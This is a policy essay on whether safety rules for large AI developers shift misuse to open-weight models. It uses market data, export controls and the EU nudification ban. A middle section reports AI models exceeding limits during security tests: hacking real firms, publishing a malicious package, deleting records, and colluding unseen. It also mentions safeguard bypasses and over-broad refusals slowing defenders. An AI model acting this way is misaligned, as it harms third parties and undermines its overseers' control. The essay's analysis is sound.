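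Police cases also show individuals making this material themselves. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation involving 19 countries. The main suspect, a Danish man, had allegedly produced AI-generated abuse images and distributed them through his own website.

Past cases are too few to estimate what share of AI misuse for biological weapons happens outside the bound firms. Anthropic's September report includes biological misuse among its seven kinds of harm, but its cases again come only from Anthropic's own service. How much harm covered firms could prevent depends on whether a would-be attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model. SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 suggests that at least one such model would not refuse, though an attacker would need much more than an answer to a test question to build a working weapon.

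## Do rules on large AI developers shift activity to developers outside the rules?

A fraudster might switch from ChatGPT to a Chinese open-weight model because ChatGPT refused a request, and a programmer might switch just to pay less. Only switches caused by a rule count as leakage, so a growing market share for models outside the rules doesn't by itself show that the rules are backfiring.

### What could move

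Users could switch to models the rules don't cover. To measure this, a researcher would have to follow the same customers across every company's models before and after a rule took effect, and compare them with customers the rule didn't affect. Market shares are a poor substitute because they also change when new customers arrive.

Developers could move too, or investors could put their money elsewhere. To detect this, a researcher would need to know where companies train models, hire staff and raise money, and how that was changing before the rule. Developers could also avoid the rule without moving. If many companies started releasing models trained with just under 10^26 operations, California's threshold, they would probably be designing around the law.

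Less careful products could also replace restricted ones. The relevant quantity is the harm per use that moves, hU in the leakage formula. Testing whether the replacement refuses dangerous requests helps estimate it, but the estimate also depends on what people do after a covered model refuses them, which the model's developer usually can't see.

### A year of growth for open-weight models

The marketplace OpenRouter has some of the best public data on which models people use. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Its figures for two weeks a year apart imply the following:

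| | Week of 1 December 2025 | Week of 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 5.4 trillion | 250 trillion |
| Open-weight share | 31% | 78% |
| Open-weight tokens | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion |
| Closed-model tokens | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion |

Closed models lost most of their share but processed about 15 times as many tokens as before, so customers as a group did not abandon them, and most of the growth in open-weight use must have been new work.

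Token counts also give heavy weight to AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task and reread their own work each time. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests. Their owners have a strong reason to look for cheap models. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter.

Most of this shift is hard to attribute to safety rules. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight developers went from almost nothing to more than half of the tokens it tracked in the year to April 2026. California's law was in force for less than four of those twelve months. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models had led American ones for 30 straight weeks by 22 November. That streak began around the start of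 May, before the US government took any of Anthropic's models off the market.

An earlier jump in Chinese models' market share came before California's law or the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. Their share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, according to RAND figures cited in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about OpenRouter's traffic.

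### Why customers choose them

Price is the reason people give most often for using Chinese models. In June, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. The gap per finished task is smaller when the cheaper model uses more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. A Gartner analyst also attributed Chinese models' success on OpenRouter to cost, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, an article on a Chinese state news site. OpenRouter's customers spend more on software implementation than on any other task, and there Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending and the leading Chinese model 10.1%.

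Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. Hedlin says that running a model on one's own machines appeals to businesses and researchers who want to adapt it to a particular task and keep their data on systems they control. Rules on closed developers did not create this preference, but a rule requiring them to store customers' data for longer could strengthen it.

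There is less evidence that customers leave because of refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. On one test of difficult computer tasks, the safeguards sent about a fifth of Fable 5's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anyone doing legitimate security work has reason to be annoyed by that, but it doesn't show how many switched to a Chinese model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

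Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for use in cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

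Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if the company is right, the order removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

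On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

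A government's sudden suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, is a useful natural experiment because the reasons for it were unrelated to what customers wanted. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line naming the model to a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project. Among the developers' pull requests with this line, 82.3% named Fable 5 in those three days. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had at most 17.7% before the suspension, so its share rose by at least 56.9 percentage points, or about 70% of what Fable 5 lost.

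The developers kept working at about the same pace, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 during the suspension. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests they merged into their projects within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). An older model from the same company seems to have been a good enough replacement for this kind of work.

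But the label names only Claude models, so Hua couldn't see anyone switching to another company. Labelled pull requests fell from 16.5% to 6.7% of all the pull requests these developers opened. If the whole drop came from developers switching companies, about 72% of the lost Fable 5 use left Anthropic. The real figure is probably far lower, because the labelled share had also been 6.7% before Fable 5 came out. Developers seem to have tried the new model for three days and then gone back to their usual habits. Some of those who did leave would have gone to OpenAI or Google, which isn't leakage because the rules bind those companies too.

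OpenRouter's traffic covers every company, and *Quantitative Analysis* gives weekly shares for June. Adding up its figures for the Chinese companies changes how they look:

| Share of OpenRouter's traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
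| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The post concludes that Z.ai mostly took the share Anthropic lost. Z.ai did gain more than Anthropic lost, but the five Chinese companies together lost ground, so Z.ai's new customers could just as easily have come from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. (The post's daily figures imply that Z.ai's share in early June was nearer 2% than zero, which makes the combined fall slightly larger.)

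The timing also suggests that Z.ai's new model mattered more than the order. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic's cut-off, so the two events are hard to separate in weekly data. In daily data, traffic to Z.ai's older model was below its usual level on each of the three days after the cut-off. It jumped only on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 first appeared on OpenRouter.

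The longer-term effect could be larger. Customers who have seen a government switch off a model may keep a second supplier ready, and Fortune reports a warning that some will choose Chinese systems for this reason. Among the developers Hua studied, only 26.9% of labelled pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it returned. This is weak evidence of lost trust, because Anthropic had limited subscribers' use of the model and had released another new model at the same time.

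### What compliance costs

The duties in California's law are mostly paperwork and testing, which are cheap compared with building a frontier model. Training with 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on fast chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs $56 million, before paying for staff, data and failed attempts. A company that employed 50 people at $400,000 each to write its safety framework, run the tests and file the reports would spend $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.1% for one with $20 billion.

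My staffing figures are invented, but compliance costs could explain why customers switch only if those figures were far too low. If Anthropic passed a 4% compliance cost on in full, Fable 5 would cost $48 per million tokens without the rules instead of $50. Compliance would have to make up 93% of Fable 5's price to account for the gap with DeepSeek's.

Safeguards that make a product worse probably burden a company more than paperwork does. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, which it says "carries real costs" with customers. Anthropic did both voluntarily, but a law requiring the same of every covered firm would give customers the same reasons to leave.

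Export controls can also burden customers directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note, warns that a business using a controlled model may have to stop its foreign employees from using it, even through internal tools that send requests automatically. A business that downloads an open-weight model avoids that work.

### Would developers or their investors leave?

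A company that moved abroad would still fall under most of these rules unless it gave up its American and European customers. It would also leave the country that has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, according to Hedlin.

Money could still go to new developers elsewhere. Gordon writes that interest in "sovereign AI", meaning models a country builds and controls itself, grew after the June order. South Korea already had a state-backed competition to build Korean-language models. Japan, however, suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another covered firm. American open-weight developers struggle to raise money, but Hedlin links this to investors' doubts about a business that gives its weights away.

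### The competition argument

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, calls Chinese developers the global default for open-weight AI. It cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier than American ones to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards. If so, users who move from American models to Chinese ones may do more harm or be more exposed to it.

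But the institute blames price and the irregular timing of American open-weight releases, and its explanation doesn't include safety rules. It proposes giving large American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. This could reduce leakage by giving people who want an open model a safer one to switch to.

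Some critics go further and accuse the large developers of wanting rules that hurt cheaper rivals. Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* says Anthropic may be getting "regulatory capture that cements one or two current leaders". *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the large American developers are warning about risk just as cheap Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported an Illinois bill similar to the California and New York laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

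The conflict of interest is real, but the laws these companies support put the heaviest duties on the companies themselves, which is the opposite of what a company trying to crush small competitors would want. A rival with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of California's requirements. The bipartisan federal draft would also apply its duties only to developers above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

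The accusation fits a ban on open-weight models much better, but the large companies disagree about such a ban. In an open letter, Microsoft and others argue that defenders need access to models as capable as the attackers' and that prohibiting open weights is the wrong response to their risks. OpenAI and Google signed it, while Anthropic did not and published its own statement, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital. Signing a letter takes little effort, so this doesn't clear OpenAI or Google of self-interest, but they are not campaigning publicly for a ban.

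Others reply that Chinese models would spread regardless of American rules, because they are good and cheap. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that foreign open models will remain available even if the United States restricts its own developers. These arguments help defend light rules, which hardly affect price or quality. They also imply that a strict rule would drive many customers to foreign models if it made American models much worse, since those customers have no loyalty to American models.

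### How wide the range is

The OpenRouter shares for the June episode are consistent with no leakage. Hua's data allow a rate of 72%, but only if every missing label was a move to an unbound model, which is unlikely. Both figures describe ordinary programmers, whereas the formula needs the leakage rate for harmful use. Criminals might switch more readily than programmers because some open-weight models refuse nothing, but the rising price of stolen accounts suggests that many criminals don't consider a free model a full replacement. The evidence is therefore consistent with a leakage rate for misuse anywhere from roughly zero to 100%.

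The harm done by each use that moves is uncertain too. A criminal who switches may end up with a model several months behind, which lowers the harm. But no company can watch a private model or close an account, so the criminal may do more with it. This table applies the leakage formula to both uncertainties and gives the share of a rule's direct benefit that survives:

| Harm per use outside the rules, compared with inside | No leakage | 25% leakage | 72% leakage | 100% leakage |
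|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 88% | 64% | 50% |
| Equal | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
| Double | 100% | 50% | −44% | −100% |

Suppose covered firms' models account for 60% of the harm from AI-assisted hacking, and a strict rule stops a fifth of that. Total harm would fall by 12% if none of the stopped misuse moved to developers outside the rule, and rise by 12% if all of it moved and did twice as much harm there. The effect of current disclosure rules should be well inside that range, mainly because they stop little misuse directly and give ordinary customers little reason to leave covered firms.

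OpenRouter is well placed to narrow the range for ordinary users because it handles the same customer's requests to different companies. It could measure how much work the accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June sent to Opus 4.8, to another covered firm or to a model outside the rules over the next 19 days. Police could help narrow the range for criminals by repeating surveys of seized computers after a company tightened its safeguards.

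## What can rules on large AI developers prevent that anti-spam law could not?

Leakage weakens a rule only when someone else can cause the harm that a covered firm stops causing. A scammer whom ChatGPT refuses may get the same text from another model. But in 2026, models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, without any criminal asking them to. If a rule had required those companies to run their tests on sealed networks, criminals abroad would not have started running careless tests in their place.

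A covered AI firm can cause serious harm by accident, so a rule that binds only covered firms can address this harm at its source. The worst an honest marketer could do by accident was annoy many people, and MX Logic never found more than 7% of spam complying with CAN-SPAM.

### Accidents at the covered firms

Anthropic describes four break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each began as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a contractor had mistakenly left the connection open.

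Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and payment credentials to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

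The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Anthropic later restarted the model from points partway through the exercise and changed the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the model misread evidence in ways that gave it reasons to continue, and was reckless in pursuing its task.

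Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. The model then copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, in exercises run by Irregular, the contractor behind Anthropic's incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Meta traced its own incident to the same contractor. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unconfirmed report that the model altered the company's internal environment. OpenAI's models got online without anyone's mistake, by exploiting a previously unknown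 vulnerability. Fortune reports that they had earlier used an internal messaging board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

Such break-ins are rare per test, but a company that tests on Anthropic's scale can expect several. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that its incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, meaning a model behaving in ways its developer does not intend. A sceptic could add that the companies have strong reasons to fix such faults even without rules. Anthropic notified the victims, published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an outside evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic thinks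 that isolating the tests from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

Voluntary disclosure was less complete elsewhere. Google confirmed its three cases only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept quiet for months, but Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, so Google may have known for only about seven weeks. California's narrow reporting duty probably would not have required any of these disclosures. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

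Containment looks like the most useful of the three. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, so it could have fully complied with a law requiring such checks and still had the accident. A law that required more hacking tests but not sealed networks could even cause more break-ins. Because several developers used the same contractor, one set of containment rules would cover much of this testing.

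Those rules would not bind a developer in a country without them. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the leading developers may recognise the danger of a model that nobody can control and never deploy it. But training gets cheaper, and eventually someone less careful can build such a model.

### What criminals get from covered firms

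A criminal who uses AI almost always depends on a model that someone else spent millions of dollars training. Levashov, by contrast, needed nothing from Telstra to run his botnets, and he would have had the same tools even if every honest company had given up email marketing.

Covered firms can supply that model without selling the criminal an account. They can publish the weights, fail to stop a thief from copying them, or let a rival train its own model on their model's answers, which is called distillation. *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google had seen a rise in distillation attempts, which it said it had detected and blocked.

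The Decoder reports that a US science adviser accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way, and says copying may explain the weak hacking scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST. The explanation is plausible because Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so its answers would teach a copier little about hacking. If so, safeguards on a covered model also limit what an open-weight copy of it can do.

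But the accusation is not proof, and the weakness did not last, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

How much a supply rule achieves depends on who else would provide the same ability, and when. Suppose an American company wants to publish a powerful model, and a Chinese company will publish an equally good one four months later. A rule that stopped the American release would keep the ability from criminals for those four months. If the Chinese company were going to publish first, the rule would not delay them at all. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but neither it nor the federal framework stops a company from publishing weights on purpose.

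Stoica's objection that restricting American developers won't stop people elsewhere is strongest here, because the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models train those models themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related point using the history of nuclear weapons. Stopping their spread took treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

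The nearest thing to uranium in AI is the huge number of chips needed to train a frontier model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner shows why the comparison fails by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In her view, a rule can keep up with whichever models are the most advanced at the time, but it can't hold back a particular ability for long.

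### Six months to prepare

Pilz and colleagues describe how an ability spreads with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

AI developers get more computing per dollar over time because chips get cheaper, and more performance per computing operation because training methods waste less. This has an "access effect", in which a given level of performance costs less each year, and a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first and stay ahead, while smaller developers reach that ability later.

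The paper reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the operations needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of the task about every six and a half months, or cut it 160-fold in four years. That roughly matches the paper's figures for training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper also cites a claim that the cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-3 language model fell by 90% in two years. At that pace, a training run that costs $56 million today would cost $560,000 in four years.

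Open-weight models shorten the gap between the first appearance of a dangerous AI ability and its reaching criminals, because a single well-funded developer can release the ability to everyone. For hacking, the gap is now a matter of months. Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. She opposes trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely, which she thinks would fail and would require ever more intrusive surveillance. But she favors modest delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply and also blocks beneficial uses. They want society to adapt alongside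 such controls.

An invented example gives an idea of what a delay is worth. A new AI ability lets criminals do 100 units of harm a month as long as every vulnerable computer system is still unprotected, and proportionally less as defenders fix them. Defenders start work when the leading developer discovers the ability, and each month they fix a share r of the systems that are still weak. If criminals get the ability after T months, then

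total harm = 100 × (1 − r)^T / r

This table compares no lead at all with a lead of six months:

| Weak systems fixed each month | Total harm, no lead | Total harm, six-month lead | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 4,429 | 11% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,470 | 26% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 531 | 47% |
| 20% | 500 | 131 | 74% |

The six-month lead prevents a much larger share of the harm for defenders who work quickly. Slow defenders avoid more harm in absolute terms, 571 units at a 2% repair rate against 369 at 20%, because more of their systems would have been open to attack during the six months. But they still suffer almost all of the harm they would have suffered without the lead. If defenders don't start repairs until the attacks begin, the delay prevents nothing. At a 10% repair rate, they suffer the same 1,000 units six months later.

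Closed developers keep their weights private for commercial reasons, so most of a six-month lead would exist without any rule, and a rule's benefit comes only from the months it adds. At a 10% repair rate, extending the lead from six months to seven lowers total harm from 531 to 478. The 30 days of early access in the June executive order could reduce harm by about as much, provided officials pass on what they learn to people who can fix the weak systems. Anti-spam law could not extend a lead in this way, because criminals already had the tools for sending spam by 2004.

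Anthropic has tried to use a lead in this way without any law requiring it. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, Fortune reports. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), the company put more than $100 million into securing critical software. Ho also notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking, so Anthropic was not far ahead of its closest rival. Its lead over open-weight models mattered more for defence and lasted at most about seven months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

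The main objection to delay is that it can also slow defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. According to Hall, these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. If such refusals cut the repair rate from 10% to 5% during the six-month lead, the lead would prevent 26% of the harm instead of 47%.

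Some advocates of open models go further and argue that everyone makes repairs faster when everyone has the model. That might be true, but in the example, immediate release beats a six-month lead only if it raises the repair rate from 10% a month to about 19%. Nobody seems to have measured repair rates well enough to show whether it would, and the rates probably differ a lot between a large bank and a small hospital.

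A lead can also disappear suddenly. Toner warns that someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The time to prepare would then be over before anyone knew about it. She doesn't claim that adapting is sure to work, and says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

### When a single misuse is severe

Spam causes many small losses, and people can correct most mistakes in handling it. An email provider can learn from the first thousand copies of a scam and block the next million. A government that passes a weak law can replace it with a better one, which will work as well against next year's spam as it would have against this year's.

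Some harm from AI misuse might be impossible to correct. Toner accepts that a single attack with a biological weapon, or on critical infrastructure, could kill thousands or even millions of people. Pilz and colleagues add that better models may not help defenders much in fields that favor the attacker. They suggest that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In such a field, the six-month lead helps little because the repair rate is close to zero. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to restrict such abilities before they spread.

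Nobody can recall published weights, so there is a strong case for acting before release, even on uncertain evidence. A developer that waits six months can still publish afterward. But waiting can also do lasting harm, since a small open-weight company could run out of money and its customers could permanently switch to a foreign model.

The same severity makes gaps in a rule more serious. A spam law that stops nine-tenths of spam removes about nine-tenths of the annoyance, whoever sends the rest. Suppose that 20 people a year seek an AI model's help with a mass-casualty attack. Eighteen are opportunists, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and two are skilled and determined, each with a 5% chance. The chance of at least one success in a year is 11.4%. A rule on covered firms deters all 18 opportunists, but the two determined attackers turn to an open-weight model. The rule has stopped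 90% of the attempts but lowered the chance of a successful attack by only about a seventh, to 9.75%.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern behind them is plausible. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing found that career criminals were more likely than opportunists to carry on after a crackdown, and the people most willing to install and modify their own model may be the most dangerous. If switching to the open-weight model halved the determined attackers' chance of success, the yearly risk would fall to 4.9%, less than half of what it was without the rule. So even in this case, a rule that doesn't cover every model can be worth having while the uncovered models are clearly worse, though it loses most of its value once they catch up.

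The rules also have gaps that don't involve foreign developers. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The training thresholds in California and the EU are far higher. A threshold low enough to cover such tools would also cover a great many harmless models, so a rule aimed at this danger would have to cover models based on what they can do.

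## What could limit harm from AI that the rules do not reach?

A protein-design tool too small to meet any current regulatory threshold could help someone design a toxin, but that person would still have to get the DNA made. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed in the journal Science that AI tools could rewrite known toxins so that the screening software often missed them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences most likely to work. Like email filters, which also had to adapt as spammers found ways around them, DNA screening works no matter who placed the order or which model they used.

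Most people who misuse an open-weight model rely on other companies. A website hosts the model file, and another company has to supply the chips unless the model is small enough to run on a home computer. These companies can limit some of the harm from people whom SB 53 doesn't bind.

### Hosts that run models

Some hosts only store models for people to download, and others run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. The Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can offer these models because the weights are public. Companies that do so include Amazon, Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks.

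A company that runs a model for its customers can do most of what OpenAI can. It can inspect requests, refuse them and close accounts, even if the model refuses nothing. Many users of the largest models depend on such a company because the models don't fit on their own hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2, published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A top gaming graphics card holds 24 to 32 gigabytes. The open-weight models in OpenRouter's count all ran on company servers. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for abandoning export controls that don't work, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

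But these hosts sell nearly the same product, and competition pushes their prices toward the cost of computing. A host that pays for monitoring and turns away suspicious customers has higher costs and loses those customers to its rivals. Internet providers had a similar reason not to block port 25.

The FCC overcame that problem among phone gateways by threatening to disconnect those that ignored illegal calls. A government could similarly require hosts to check requests for a few serious harms and keep out customers they have banned. Leakage would probably be higher than it was for robocalls, though, because a foreign robocaller needs an American company to let the call in, whereas anyone can send a prompt to a server in another country and read the answer.

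Washington has considered cruder measures. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) mentions liability for companies that host Chinese models, and sanctions. Such liability would depend on a model's origin rather than how customers use it, so a host could comply by switching to an American model and continue to ignore misuse.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Sites that store models have less control, because deleting a file does not remove it from computers that have already downloaded it. They can still make the file harder for casual users to find. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman when given a plain prompt. Moderation was rare, at 3%.

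Payment companies put pressure on one such site, Civitai, where people share image-generation models, including small add-on files that teach a model to draw one particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads. Of these models, 96% targeted women.

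In May 2025 Civitai announced that its card processor was dropping it for allowing explicit AI images. That same week Civitai banned models and images of real people, partly because of payment pressure and partly, it said, because of new laws. Thousands of these files disappeared from the main site without any authority having to identify the uploaders.

By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media, a technology news site. If that count is comparable with the Oxford researchers' figure, about one in seven had reappeared on one other site within two months. That share is a poor measure of how much use moved elsewhere. It could be too low, because one copy can serve everybody who wants it, or too high, because many of the 5,000 may have been backups that nobody downloaded. Comparing downloads before and after the ban would help measure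 that.

Card complaints hurt sellers of pirated software because their shops couldn't survive without sales. Most people who upload models to Hugging Face aren't selling anything, so a bank has no payments to cut off. Payment pressure is better suited to "nudification" apps, since many charge customers for turning ordinary photos into fake nudes.

### The European ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A provider breaks the law if its system's purpose is to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*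 (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A user breaks the law only if they use a system in order to make such material.

A general image tool that undresses people on request could therefore fall under the ban. The ban's reach is less clear if the user first has to install one of the add-on files that Civitai used to carry. If regulators treat that as a significant modification, the ban would not apply to the maker of the underlying model.

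Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification business with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €70,000. That may not deter a profitable one, though regulators can also order a system off the market.

The ban is three days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline from a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Eight had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside the member's biography or portrait. Repeating the search in a year would give an early indication of whether the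 ban works, if it also covered new sites. The number of members on gateway pages should change first, because the ban targets the tools and not images already in circulation.

Most of the harm in the audit came from small sites, often offshore. Shultz and colleagues therefore want to impose duties on the businesses those sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers, hosts and the registrars that sell web addresses. Apple or Google can remove an app from its store for everyone at once, but the same service can continue as a website. A registrar can take away the website's address, but Levchenko's team found that spammers could replace an address within minutes. Payment providers probably have the most leverage of the four.

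The ban also lets companies export systems that the EU prohibits at home, a gap that EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, criticizes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). A European nudification company could obey the ban and keep selling to customers outside the EU. Canada's spam law, by contrast, did more for Americans than for Canadians.

### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. American export law exempts software that is already widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Published weights seem to fit that exemption better than a closed model does, which suggests that one chokepoint comes before publication.

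The government could control model weights before they are published. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but not those of open-weight models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026.

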